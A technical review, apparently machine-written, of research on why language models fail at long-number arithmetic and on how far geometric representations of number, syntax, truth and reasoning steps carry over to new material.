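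The carry errors occurred roughly as if each borderline column had the same independent chance p of going wrong. A sum with n such columns is then correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so if p is 1%, a 100-digit sum is correct about 82% of the time and a 1,000-digit sum about 13%. A model can therefore fail at long addition without its rule breaking down at any particular length. Misalignment is different because one shift can make every later digit wrong.

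Ni reran the Number Cookbook on newer models and reports both scores. "Long" here means lengths that Ni classes as out of domain.

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal thinking | Gemini 3, high thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, short | 76.6% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| Exact match, long | 40.2% | 50.0% | 63.4% | 85.0% |
| Digits right, short | 89.5% | 88.2% | – | – |
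| Digits right, long | 65.2% | 62.0% | – | – |

If digit accuracy is roughly an average over answers, these scores imply that Claude's wrong answers to the long problems had only about 24% of their digits right, and GPT-5.4's about 42%. A single carry error would leave far more digits correct. The figures need caution because they pool many tasks, including fractions, and Ni does not give the boundary between short and long problems in digits or know the models' training range. The preprint also credits the Number Cookbook to the wrong authors.

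Thinking has a large effect on Gemini's results, but even in the "minimal" setting the model probably did some of its working in the answer. It produced no hidden reasoning in that setting, but its visible output averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 in the high setting. The best recent figures for models with no room to write steps come from small models. Bolton and colleagues allowed at most ten new tokens per answer. Gemma-4-E2B got 40% of products of two-digit numbers right, but 0.8% of products of a three-digit and a four-digit number. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% right for numbers with one or two digits and 26.5% for three-digit numbers.

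The newest scores for frontier models come from tests that allow chain of thought. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 31 October 2026, most at a high reasoning setting. The set-up mentions no tools and limits each answer to 32,768 tokens. The comparison was meant to test Mohsenvand's own system, which was set up differently and solved all 220 problems. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20 for six of the ten models.

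| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 10-digit products | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 19 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 |

The best models no longer do badly on sums of up to 100 digits when they can reason at length, although Bie and colleagues found that all frontier models did. But a model that answers all 20 problems correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 14%. Many failures on the longest problems happened because the model ran out of tokens, not because it got the rule for addition wrong. This explains 8 of Gemini's 11 failures on 1,000-digit sums and 17 of DeepSeek's 18.

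GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every answer, so their seven wrong answers looked as complete as the right ones. The wrong answers differed from the true sum in 1 to 637 digits. The top three models multiplied 20-digit numbers correctly every time but got 5 of 60 sums of 300-digit numbers wrong. By the school method, multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit multiplications, while adding two 300-digit numbers takes 300 simple additions. The models may multiply in larger blocks, which would take fewer steps, but the result suggests that they have more trouble keeping their place in a long string than carrying out many steps.

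### Position, tokens, rarity or the number code

Other results suggest that models have trouble tracking digit positions. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o returned the requested digit from the longest numbers only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Models were also better at picking the larger of two numbers when both had the same length and began with the same digits. This should be harder because more digits need comparing, but the numbers are already aligned.

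The way a model encodes position also affects how well it generalises to longer numbers. Yang and colleagues trained small models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of up to twenty. RoPE, which is common in current language models, rotates vectors by an angle that depends on their position. Models with RoPE generalised worse than models with no position encoding and models with ALiBi, which weakens attention to distant tokens. Yang and colleagues conclude that RoPE leads models to learn a shortcut tied to length. Ni argues that ALiBi should harm addition because carries can depend on distant digits, but the experiment showed the opposite, at least for numbers of this length.

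Tokenisation clearly affects the errors, but they remain even when all tokens are the same length. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, and Bie and colleagues found it more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. Token size also influences how far numbers are misaligned. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also seem to use three-digit tokens, most often misaligned numbers by three places, while Gemini and Gemma, which use one-digit tokens, typically misaligned them by one. But the models with one-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, and Shintani's model failed even though its input was split into single characters.

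Long numbers are also rare in ordinary text. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found that language models did better on arithmetic problems whose numbers occurred more often in the training data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the Number Cookbook tasks, with examples of every length, and it then matched or beat GPT-4o on several of them. The model evidently had enough capacity for those tasks but had been trained on too few examples of them before fine-tuning.

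Rarity does not rule out the other explanations, because more examples of a given length will improve accuracy at that length whatever the underlying fault. Numbers of 99 digits are also unlikely to be much more common in text than numbers of 98 digits, so rarity alone does not explain why GPT-5 tends to add them more accurately.

This leaves the number code itself, the circles and lines inside the model. If a model turns the whole string into one internal quantity, longer strings become larger quantities, and the straight-line problem returns. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) describe a small model that learned binary addition and multiplication. Their experiments suggest that it works this way, converting the digits to a value, computing with the value and converting the result back. They chose binary because similar inputs can have very different answers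 (0110 + 0001 is 0111, but 0111 + 0001 is 1000), so interpolating between similar strings would not help.

Bolton and colleagues' results fit a code of this kind in one model, Qwen3.5-2B. Its wrong tens digits usually had the right parity, and its wrong products were off by only 1.1% on average. A model that combined a period-2 circle with an estimate of size would be expected to make errors like these.

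The circular code is less likely to cause the failures on long numbers in general. If a tokeniser splits numbers into groups of three digits, no token is larger than 999, so the circles only have to represent familiar values, however long the number is. Noise in the code can still push a carry across a threshold, but it does not explain why a model adds the right digits in the wrong columns.

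## What makes arithmetic carry over to longer numbers

When large models add long numbers, most of their errors are misaligned columns and wrong carries. In small transformers trained from scratch, writing the units digit first makes carrying easy, and a position code that marks place value keeps the columns aligned. With such changes, transformers have added numbers five to seven times longer than any in their training data. Networks that repeat one small step have handled numbers hundreds of times longer, but mostly when their training data included every step of the calculation.

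### Units first

The sum 44444 + 55555 is 99999, but 44444 + 55556 is 100000, so a model that writes from left to right needs every carry in advance. If the numbers and the answer are written backwards, the model starts with the units and can deal with one column at a time. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, give the rule for a column with digits a and b and incoming carry c:

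digit = remainder of a + b + c on division by the base

next carry = 1 if a + b + c is at least the base, otherwise 0

No token stores the carry, but the model can recover it from the previous column. In base 10, that column produced a carry if its two digits sum to 10 or more, and none if they sum to 8 or less. If they sum to 9, it produced a carry only if the model wrote a 0 there. For example, with the digits reversed, 17 + 26 becomes 71 + 62. The model first writes 3, the last digit of 7 + 6 = 13. Because 13 is at least 10, there is a carry, so the next digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output is 34, which is 43 in the usual order.

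A long run of columns that sum to 9 requires a lot of precision in the usual order, but it makes this method no harder because the network only ever has to check three digits of the previous column.

Dawes and colleagues also show that the usual carry rule is one of several valid ones in any base above 2. In base 3, for instance, the digits can be −1, 0 and 1 instead of 0, 1 and 2. Then 1 + 1 gives −1 with a carry of 1, because 3 − 1 = 2. This system carries for two of the nine pairs of digits instead of three, but the carry can be −1 as well as 1. Dawes and colleagues trained networks with different carry rules and found that how well the networks learned depended closely on the rule's structure. Even simple networks generalised far beyond their training data when both the rule and the input format were right.

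Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* that reversing the digits made addition much easier to learn, but their models still failed on numbers longer than those in training.

### Lining up the columns

Even when the digits are reversed, a network still has to match the two digits in each column. If every digit is a token, those two digits are six tokens apart in a sum of five-digit numbers and 21 tokens apart in a sum of twenty-digit numbers. A network that has learned to use the digit six tokens back will use the wrong digit in the longer sum.

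Unfamiliar distances between tokens cause errors even when the input is no longer than in training. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, in an input window of fixed length. Accuracy fell at delays outside that range. Networks with no position encoding generalised best, and those with RoPE generalised worst.

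*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish et al., 2024) solves the problem with position codes called Abacus embeddings. Each digit gets a code for its place within its own number, so all the units digits share one code and all the tens digits share another. The network can then find the digits to add in each column by matching their codes. During training, the codes start from a random number. If they start at 58, the units digits get code 58 and the tens digits get 59. The network therefore trains on the codes it will need for the 90th place without seeing a 90-digit number.

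This answers the objection that the codes for new positions are untrained, but only up to the largest code used in training. McLeish and colleagues trained networks on numbers of up to 20 digits and reached about 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. On sums longer than those in training, a standard transformer with the codes was 92.9% accurate, and also reusing the network's layers raised this to 99.1%.

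Cho and colleagues (2024) used a similar idea in *Position Coupling*, giving the same position number to all digits of the same place value, including those in the answer. Their one-layer transformer, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, could add 200-digit numbers. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) report that the method is over 95% accurate on numbers six to seven times longer than those in training. They also mention a larger run that generalised from 160 digits to 500.

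In both methods, someone who already knows how addition works tells the network which digits belong together. This is harder for multiplication, where one digit of the answer depends on many pairs of digits from different places. According to Papazov and colleagues, a network that used a later version of position coupling and wrote out intermediate steps was trained on products of two ten-digit numbers. In a typical run, it still got at least 78.55% of answers right when multiplying numbers of 20 and 15 digits.

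### Results that vary between runs

A good format does not guarantee that addition will carry over to longer numbers. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained transformers on numbers of up to 40 digits and reached more than 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums. But the result depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, and networks that did equally well on familiar lengths could differ widely in accuracy on longer ones.

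One would expect this if several rules fit the training data and chance decides which one the network learns. In that case, a single successful run shows that an architecture can learn a rule that works on longer numbers, but not that it usually will.

Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, studied the same problem in looped transformers, which apply one block of layers again and again:

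state after t loops = Block(state after t − 1 loops + original input)

A looped network reuses the same block of layers, so it can run more loops on a longer sum without new weights. Kuo and colleagues trained looped networks with a three-layer block and no position encoding on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, written in the usual order. An ordinary transformer with 60 separate layers, which does as much computation as 20 loops, failed on numbers slightly longer than those in training. Some looped networks still gave right answers for much longer numbers, so extra depth alone does not explain their success.

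Other looped networks failed almost as soon as the ordinary transformers did. The looped networks still differed from each other when Kuo and colleagues fixed either the starting weights or the order of the examples. They suspected that the cause was the way training sets the number of loops. If a network always uses one loop per digit, it only has to be right after exactly that many loops, and its answer may change if it runs for one more. They tried varying the number at random, and they tried a learned stopping rule, in which a small extra part of the network sets the number of loops and is trained to favour numbers that lead to low error. The table gives average accuracy over binary sums of 20 to 60 digits in 32 runs.

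| Loops during training | With its own stopping rule | With the best loop count picked afterwards | Spread between runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 17.8% | 34.2% | 7.4 points |
| One per digit | 14.3% | 22.1% | 9.9 points |
| One per digit, plus or minus up to 5 | 29.6% | 30.9% | 5.9 points |
| Learned | 39.2% | 45.0% | 2.7 points |

The third column uses the correct answers to pick the loop count, so it measures what the network could do with perfect stopping. The spread is for that column. The learned rule was the most accurate and the most consistent, but even with perfect stopping its average stayed above 90% only up to 30 digits.

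Consistent results across runs also don't guarantee generalisation. In a copying task, the spread between runs was 13.2 points with one loop per digit and 2.7 with the learned stopping rule. But when the learned rule decided when to stop, the model got only 41.3% of the longer inputs right, compared with 54.4% for random variation in the number of loops. Kuo and colleagues conclude that training can reliably settle on a computation that does not extend to longer inputs.

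### One layer of brackets at a time

Looped networks do much better when their design determines which part of the problem they solve next. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a looped transformer that evaluates fully bracketed expressions from the inside out. In ((2 + 3) * 4) modulo 10, the first pass replaces (2 + 3) with 5, and the second replaces (5 * 4) with 0, the last digit of 20. The network stops when no brackets remain.

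Each pass finds the innermost brackets by adding 1 for every opening bracket and subtracting 1 for every closing one. A mask then hides everything except the deepest expressions, and a small MLP acts as a lookup table for their values. For logical expressions, the table has only eight entries, one for each way of applying AND, OR or NOT to true and false, ignoring the order of the inputs. The network replaces its internal values with exact ones at every pass, so errors cannot build up.

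Ito and colleagues trained networks on expressions of depth 1 and 2 and tested them on 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30. The expressions covered modular arithmetic, logic and ListOps, a set of problems with nested operations such as taking a maximum. Every reported accuracy was 100%, even on a ListOps expression of more than 41,000 tokens.

Those averages can only cover the runs that converged. All ten runs converged on arithmetic, but one in ten failed to converge on each of the other two tasks. The comparison networks, which were looped transformers without the special mask, were included only if they reached 95% accuracy on both training depths. On arithmetic and ListOps, one run in five did so for each type of position encoding, and Ito and colleagues say the others had not finished training. All those that qualified did badly at depth 3. On arithmetic, their accuracy was between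 10% and 23%, where chance is 10%.

Few runs qualified for the comparison, so it cannot show that ordinary looped transformers never learn the rule. The special design clearly succeeded, but its designers supplied the order of evaluation, the masks and the rounding. The arithmetic also uses single digits modulo 10, so no carrying is involved. Ito and colleagues say that their method does not directly support long addition with carries.

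### Training on every step

Papazov and colleagues achieved the largest extension of ordinary addition, by training a network to carry out a written procedure. The network controls a pointer on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step it reads the symbol under the pointer, writes a symbol and moves one cell or stops. It has an internal state h, a list of numbers that it updates with

new h = A[x] · h,

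where x is the symbol it has just read and A[x] is a learned matrix for that symbol. Two further sets of matrices, also multiplied by h, give scores for what to write and where to move, and the network takes the option with the highest score.

The training data show what a correct procedure reads, writes and does at every step, but not its internal state. For instance, they don't show when the procedure is holding a carry, only that the same symbols sometimes lead to a different digit. The network has to learn to store the information that determines which digit to write.

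| Task | Training traces | Longest training numbers | Success up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

The last column gives the longest lengths the researchers tested, and the networks had not failed by then. To pass at each length, a network had to get every step right on ten random pairs of numbers and on numbers made of one repeated digit, which include the cases with the longest carries. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s takes about 50 million steps.

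These are the best runs, and other learning-rate settings did worse. Papazov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested these settings with a single random seed, so the tests don't show that the method is reliable. But two standard types of recurrent network reached the same limits on binary addition and multiplication when trained in the same way, so the result does not depend on the special form of the update.

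An earlier system added 5,000-digit numbers after training on 200 traces with at most three digits. Its traces marked where each subroutine began and ended, which is information that Papazov and colleagues leave out.

Papazov and colleagues built controllers by hand that match every correct trace for numbers of the training lengths but stop too early on longer ones. No amount of data at the training lengths could rule these controllers out. They are only slightly more complicated than the correct ones, with 14 internal states instead of 11 for binary addition and 38 instead of 32 for binary multiplication. Some of the trained networks were large enough to contain them, yet in each relevant set of runs, five of the six configurations reached the testing limit. Training evidently favours rules that extend to longer numbers, at least with this design and starting point, but Papazov and colleagues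 do not know why.

They also extracted a finite table of states and transitions from trained networks and proved that it adds or multiplies numbers of any length. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them. A proof about the table covers the network itself only if the network keeps following the table. In one version of the design, this holds if

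μ > ε + 2ρ,

where μ is the smallest lead that the right action has over any other, ε is the furthest the internal state drifts from an exact one, and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. The drift has to stay below this limit however long the calculation runs. Tests support that assumption, but the researchers have not proved it.

### Short programs and long strings

In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Hattie Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in a language called RASP-L solves the task for every length. RASP-L consists of operations that a transformer can carry out easily, such as selecting earlier tokens and combining their values, and does not allow arbitrary calculations with positions. Addition in its usual form needs a complicated RASP-L program, but a simpler one is enough when the digits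 are reversed and labelled with their places. The conjecture fits the success of those formats.

Huang and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version with a related language, C-RASP, whose programs work by counting symbols. To check brackets nested at most four deep, for example, such a program tests at every position whether

0 ≤ opening brackets so far − closing brackets so far ≤ 4,

and at the end whether the two counts are equal. As Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, the theorem covers an idealised way of learning and guarantees success only eventually. It does not say how long the training examples must be.

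Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute such a length in general, even for C-RASP programs with only two levels of counting. Suppose a learner knows the maximum size of the right program and sees every string up to some length, correctly labelled. It can identify the program's behaviour only if any two programs within the size limit that behave differently give different answers on at least one of those strings. The proof turns equations in whole numbers into C-RASP programs that accept at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution. If the length were computable, an algorithm could decide whether each such equation has a solution, which is known to be impossible.

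The result applies to transformers whose precision inside attention grows with the length of the input. If the precision is fixed everywhere, a sufficient length can still be computed, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the network. For example, a short program that accepts only strings with at least 2²⁰ copies of the letter a behaves exactly like one that rejects everything, until the strings are about a million letters long.

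Yang and colleagues offer these bounds as one reason why length generalisation always eventually fails in practice. The argument is weaker for addition, because the bounds concern the hardest programs in a class and the theorems are about accepting or rejecting strings. Real training also favours some rules over others, as the binary controllers show. But the theory explains why passing a test at any particular length cannot, in general, prove that a network has learned a rule. Papazov and colleagues prove a similar result for their pointer-moving controllers, so they examined the controllers' internal structure as well as testing them.

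### Better maps of number values

If networks fail on large numbers because their geometric representation of numbers is poor, building in a good one should fix the failures. Golkar and colleagues (2023) tried this with *xVal*, which represents every number as the same vector scaled by the number's value, so all numbers lie on one line. The network also outputs a value instead of digits, which suits measurements better than exact sums.

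The line does not continue indefinitely inside the network either, because most transformers rescale each vector to a standard size. So xVal first scales all the numbers in its data to lie between −5 and 5. If the number vector and the position code have length 1 and are at right angles, the coordinate for a value x after the transformer's rescaling is x/√(1 + x²), which stays below 1 however large x gets.

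| Value | Coordinate after rescaling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 |
| 5 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.99995 |

Values from 10 upwards all fall in the last 0.5% of the scale, so larger numbers soon become almost impossible to tell apart.

Tianyi Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), who had earlier found Fourier features in GPT-2-XL, designed a number encoding called *FoNE* with circles built in by hand. It represents each number as a single token, with one circle for each digit, of periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. On six-digit decimal addition, models using this encoding reached 99% accuracy with 64 times less data than models using digit or word-piece tokens. They also got perfect scores on more than 100,000 test problems in addition, subtraction and multiplication.

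These headline results show that a good representation helps a great deal with numbers of the size seen in training. Outside that range, the formula still gives every number a correct position, which a table of learned embeddings cannot do, but the network may not have been trained on those positions. Numbers below 1,000 cover only the first 36 degrees of the period-10,000 circle, while 5,000 lies at 180 degrees. A network that had learned exact rotation would handle 5,000 correctly, but there is no reason to expect this of one that had learned an approximation for the first 36 degrees.

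### Map or repeated rule

In Wei's multiplication experiment, a suitable layout was not enough for a network to generalise to larger grids. One network succeeded by updating each cell from its neighbours. Transformers with the same training examples and rounding failed, as did Mamba, another type of sequence model. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention, which spreads differently over a larger grid even when the local step is the same.

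Repeating a local rule is not enough by itself either. An older network, the Neural GPU of Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), also repeated a local update but learned only from questions and answers. After training on numbers of up to 20 binary digits, it could add random numbers with 2,000 digits, but Price and colleagues (2016) found that it failed on long carries, which are rare in random sums. The table compares how the networks locate the digits they need and what they were trained on.

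| Network and task | How it finds the digits | Training showed | Longest training numbers | Worked up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus embeddings, addition | labels for place value | answers | 20 digits | 100 digits |
| Position coupling, addition | labels for place value | answers | 30 digits | 200 digits |
| Kuo and colleagues, binary addition | attention, no labels | answers | 19 digits | 30 digits |
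| Neural GPU, binary addition | neighbouring cells | answers | 20 digits | 2,000 digits, except long carries |
| Wei, binary multiplication | neighbouring cells | every step | 6 digits | 4,096 digits |
| Papazov and colleagues, decimal addition | pointer, one cell at a time | every step | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |

The longest extensions come from networks that apply a fixed rule to nearby cells and were trained on every step of the calculation. These two conditions occur together in the last two rows, so the table can't show how much each contributes. The Neural GPU's results suggest that a network can handle much longer numbers by repeating a local rule, without training on worked steps, but that the rule it learns may be wrong in rare cases.

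A network extends arithmetic to longer numbers by repeating the same column rule, with a layout that brings the right digits to it. Place-value labels, which are a kind of map of digit positions, clearly help because they let the network reuse the rule wherever the labels match. A smooth map of number values has a more limited role. It can help a network learn sums of familiar size from fewer examples, and a circular arrangement of the ten digits could well carry out the addition within a column.

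## Whether maps of logic, language and algebraic expressions hold on new material

Words, statements and formulas lack the order that lets numbers be placed along a line or a circle, but researchers have still found regular geometry in how networks represent words and statements. They know much less about how networks represent formulas, where most of the evidence is about whether the networks' answers are correct.

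### Arithmetic with words

The best-known map of language is word2vec's, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to that of "queen". In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested such sums on 19,544 questions about capital cities, opposites, verb tenses and other relations. Their best model gave exactly the right word about 66% of the time. It had learned its vectors from ordinary text and was not trained on analogies, so this was a held-out test of familiar words in new combinations.

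The scoring made the map look more regular than it was. The program returned the word nearest to the computed point, excluding the three words in the question. Suppose "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 2) and "king" at (10, 1), so the computed point is (10, 2). If "queen" is at (11, 1), it has the same second coordinate as "king", although that coordinate separates "woman" from "man". The word nearest to (10, 2) is "king", but the program skips it and returns "queen", which counts as correct.

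In *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies*, Linzen (2016) found this problem in practice. When he allowed the words in the question as answers, the search usually returned one of them. For some relations, such as singular and plural, a program that ignored the first two words and returned the nearest neighbour of the third also did well. A high score may therefore show only that related words are close together, not that the same step always leads from a word to its partner.

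### Trees and categories

Newer language models give a word a different vector in each sentence, which leaves room for grammar. Linguists draw a sentence as a tree of links between words. In "the dog chased the cat", "chased" links to "dog" and "cat", and each noun links to its own "the", so the path from the first "the" to "cat" has three links. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B that makes distances match such paths:

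number of links between words i and j ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

where hᵢ is the model's vector for word i. In BERT, a Google model from 2018, these distances recovered about 82% of the links in new sentences from the same newspaper. Linking each word to the next one recovers 49%.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) made this held-out test harder in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* by replacing ordinary words with invented ones while keeping the grammar intact. Probes trained on normal sentences did worse in every setting, and one of the two kinds of probe dropped by an average of 15.4 percentage points, though most still beat the baselines. Part of the apparent map of grammar is therefore a map of meaning, since someone who knows that dogs chase cats can guess some of the links between words without using grammar.

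*A Polar Coordinate System Represents Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simon, D'Ascoli and colleagues, 2024) adds that the direction from one word's vector to another's encodes the type of syntactic link between them, such as subject or object. Similar links had similar directions at different levels of nesting. A model would need this consistency to handle sentences with unusually deep nesting, but the consistency does not show that it can handle them.

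*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model's vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird", so making a word more bird-like doesn't make it less of an animal. Sister categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a triangle, or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The pattern held for more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The right angles are weak evidence by themselves, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.016, where 0 means exactly perpendicular.

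### New commands from familiar words

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a small artificial language for testing whether networks can use grammar on new material. The network translates commands into actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. The table shows the results for recurrent networks.

| Test | What was new | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | Random commands of the same kinds | 99.8% |
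| Out-of-range | Outputs of 24 to 48 actions, after at most 22 in training | 20.8% at best |
| New combination | "Jump" with other words, after "jump" alone in training | 1.2% at best |

Accuracy was about 90% in the same kind of test with "turn left" as the isolated command. The networks had seen the action for turning left in many contexts, because it also occurs in the translations of other commands such as "walk left", but they had seen the action for "jump" in only one.

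Researchers have since solved both hard tests, but not always with the same method. Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on a stream of small tasks in which word meanings kept changing (*Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*). On SCAN, it learned to put a known word in new places, getting more than 99% of the new "jump" commands right, but it still failed on longer outputs. *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reached 100% on both tests by having a network control a small symbolic machine.

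A large language model's training data contains most common words in most combinations, so a test of generalisation needs subtler changes. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares prompts that differ only in a negation. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" should give another answer after "is not", preferably another city. When models did change their answers, the new ones belonged to the right category between 87.2% and 97.8% of the time. But the more confident a model was in its original answer, the less often it changed it. Models also tended to give particular answers under negation, which helped unless "not" excluded the answer they tended to give. Overall, the models had a good map of categories but were much less reliable at applying "not".

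### A direction for truth

Negation is also a good test of whether a network has a map of truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, averaged a model's vectors for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones. The difference is a direction, and a new statement counts as true if its vector lies far enough along it. Shifting the vectors along this direction made Llama models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false.

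The direction also carried over to new topics. A probe trained on comparisons of numbers, such as "fifty is larger than thirty", classified translations of Spanish words with 97% accuracy in both sizes of Llama 2 tested. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether the wording alone could explain this. A classifier given only the words and short phrases, without the model's vectors, scored 49% on the same transfer. Probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities scored 96% and 99% on negated translations, against 50% for the wording-only classifier. This is the strongest evidence that a map of logic holds on new material. However, the new statements were as short and simple as the old ones, so these results don't test transfer to harder statements.

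A probe trained only on plain statements can fail badly on negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements, but those in layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on negated ones.

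A score of 0 means that the probe ranked the statements in exactly the wrong order. This would happen if the early layers encode whether the city and the country belong together. Paris and France belong together, so "Paris is in France" is true but "Paris is not in France" is false. A probe trained the same way on the middle layers handled both affirmative and negated statements.

This helps settle an earlier disagreement. Bürger and colleagues (2024) found two directions, one that works for all statements and one that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues show that the balance between them depends on the layer. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than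 the reversing one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found strong transfer to simple logical variations and weaker transfer to broad sets of quiz questions.

Statements that take more steps to check are an out-of-range test, and here the direction mostly fails. The scores below come from layer 25.

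| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52 | Simple facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Counts over two cities | Counts over five cities | 0.57 |
| Equations with two operations | Equations with three operations | under 0.65 |

A probe trained on sums can tell true statements about cities from false ones, yet oddly, one trained on two operations is close to guessing on three. For the counts over five cities, a probe trained on the same task reached 0.82, so the model encoded the answer, but along another direction. For three operations, even a probe trained on that task scored only 0.59 with one form of the prompt. The model may not have worked out those equations, in which case it had no truth value to encode. Poulis and colleagues did not check the model's own answers, so their results don't show whether the map failed or the model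 never did the calculation. All four of their models are also small, with 2 to 9 billion weights.

Probes also score lower when statements are altered. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos, changed the word order and translated statements into French and Spanish. They retrained their probes on each altered set, so low scores could not result from reusing a direction learned from the original statements. On those original, simple statements, their probes of Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. Scores fell steadily as the statements became less like ordinary text, even for exam questions that the model answered correctly. The decline may overstate how fragile the knowledge is, because enough typos can make a city's name unrecognisable to anyone.

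These findings matter for attempts to make models more truthful by adding a truth direction to their vectors. Goodfire points out that such steering works reliably only if the underlying geometry is linear. The evidence for linear geometry is mostly limited to short factual statements in the later layers.

### Reasoning as a path

A single direction describes a finished statement, but Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, treat an argument as a path with one point for each step. They had GPT-5 write out 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps each, on 20 topics and in four languages. They then fed the texts to Qwen and Llama models and took an average vector for each step. Velocity is the change from one step's vector to the next. Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points, or 0 if the points lie in a straight line. For example,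 the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on a circle of radius 0.71, so their curvature is 1.41.

The table shows how similar two paths were on average in Qwen3 0.6B when the texts shared their logic, their topic or their language.

| Shared by the texts | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

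Position mostly reflects the language, whereas curvature mostly reflects the logic. Shuffling the steps lowered the similarity between texts with the same logic to 0.02 in velocity and curvature. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn logical structure from predicting text alone.

Their control does not exclude a simpler explanation. Texts written from one template probably have long and short sentences, conditions and conclusions in the same places, which could bend each text's path in the same way. Shuffling the steps would destroy that match too. The models also only read the arguments, and Zhou and colleagues say they cannot relate the geometry to whether a model reasons correctly. The study therefore compares maps across topics and languages but does not test whether a model can follow a new argument.

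Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, studied paths that a model produces itself. They asked three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps, and trained probes to identify which step the model had reached. For the version trained to follow instructions, the probes also worked on harder mathematics and general knowledge questions, with at least 0.85 accuracy for every step. The probes transferred well, but what they detect is fairly simple, since a model that numbers its steps has to track the step number.

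Right and wrong solutions followed similar paths at first and separated near the end. A predictor that used the last part of the path could distinguish them before the answer appeared, but it transferred poorly.

| Test for the correctness predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New school problems, same format | 0.87 |
| Harder mathematics | 0.73 |
| General knowledge questions | 0.64 |
| School problems, free format | 0.60 |

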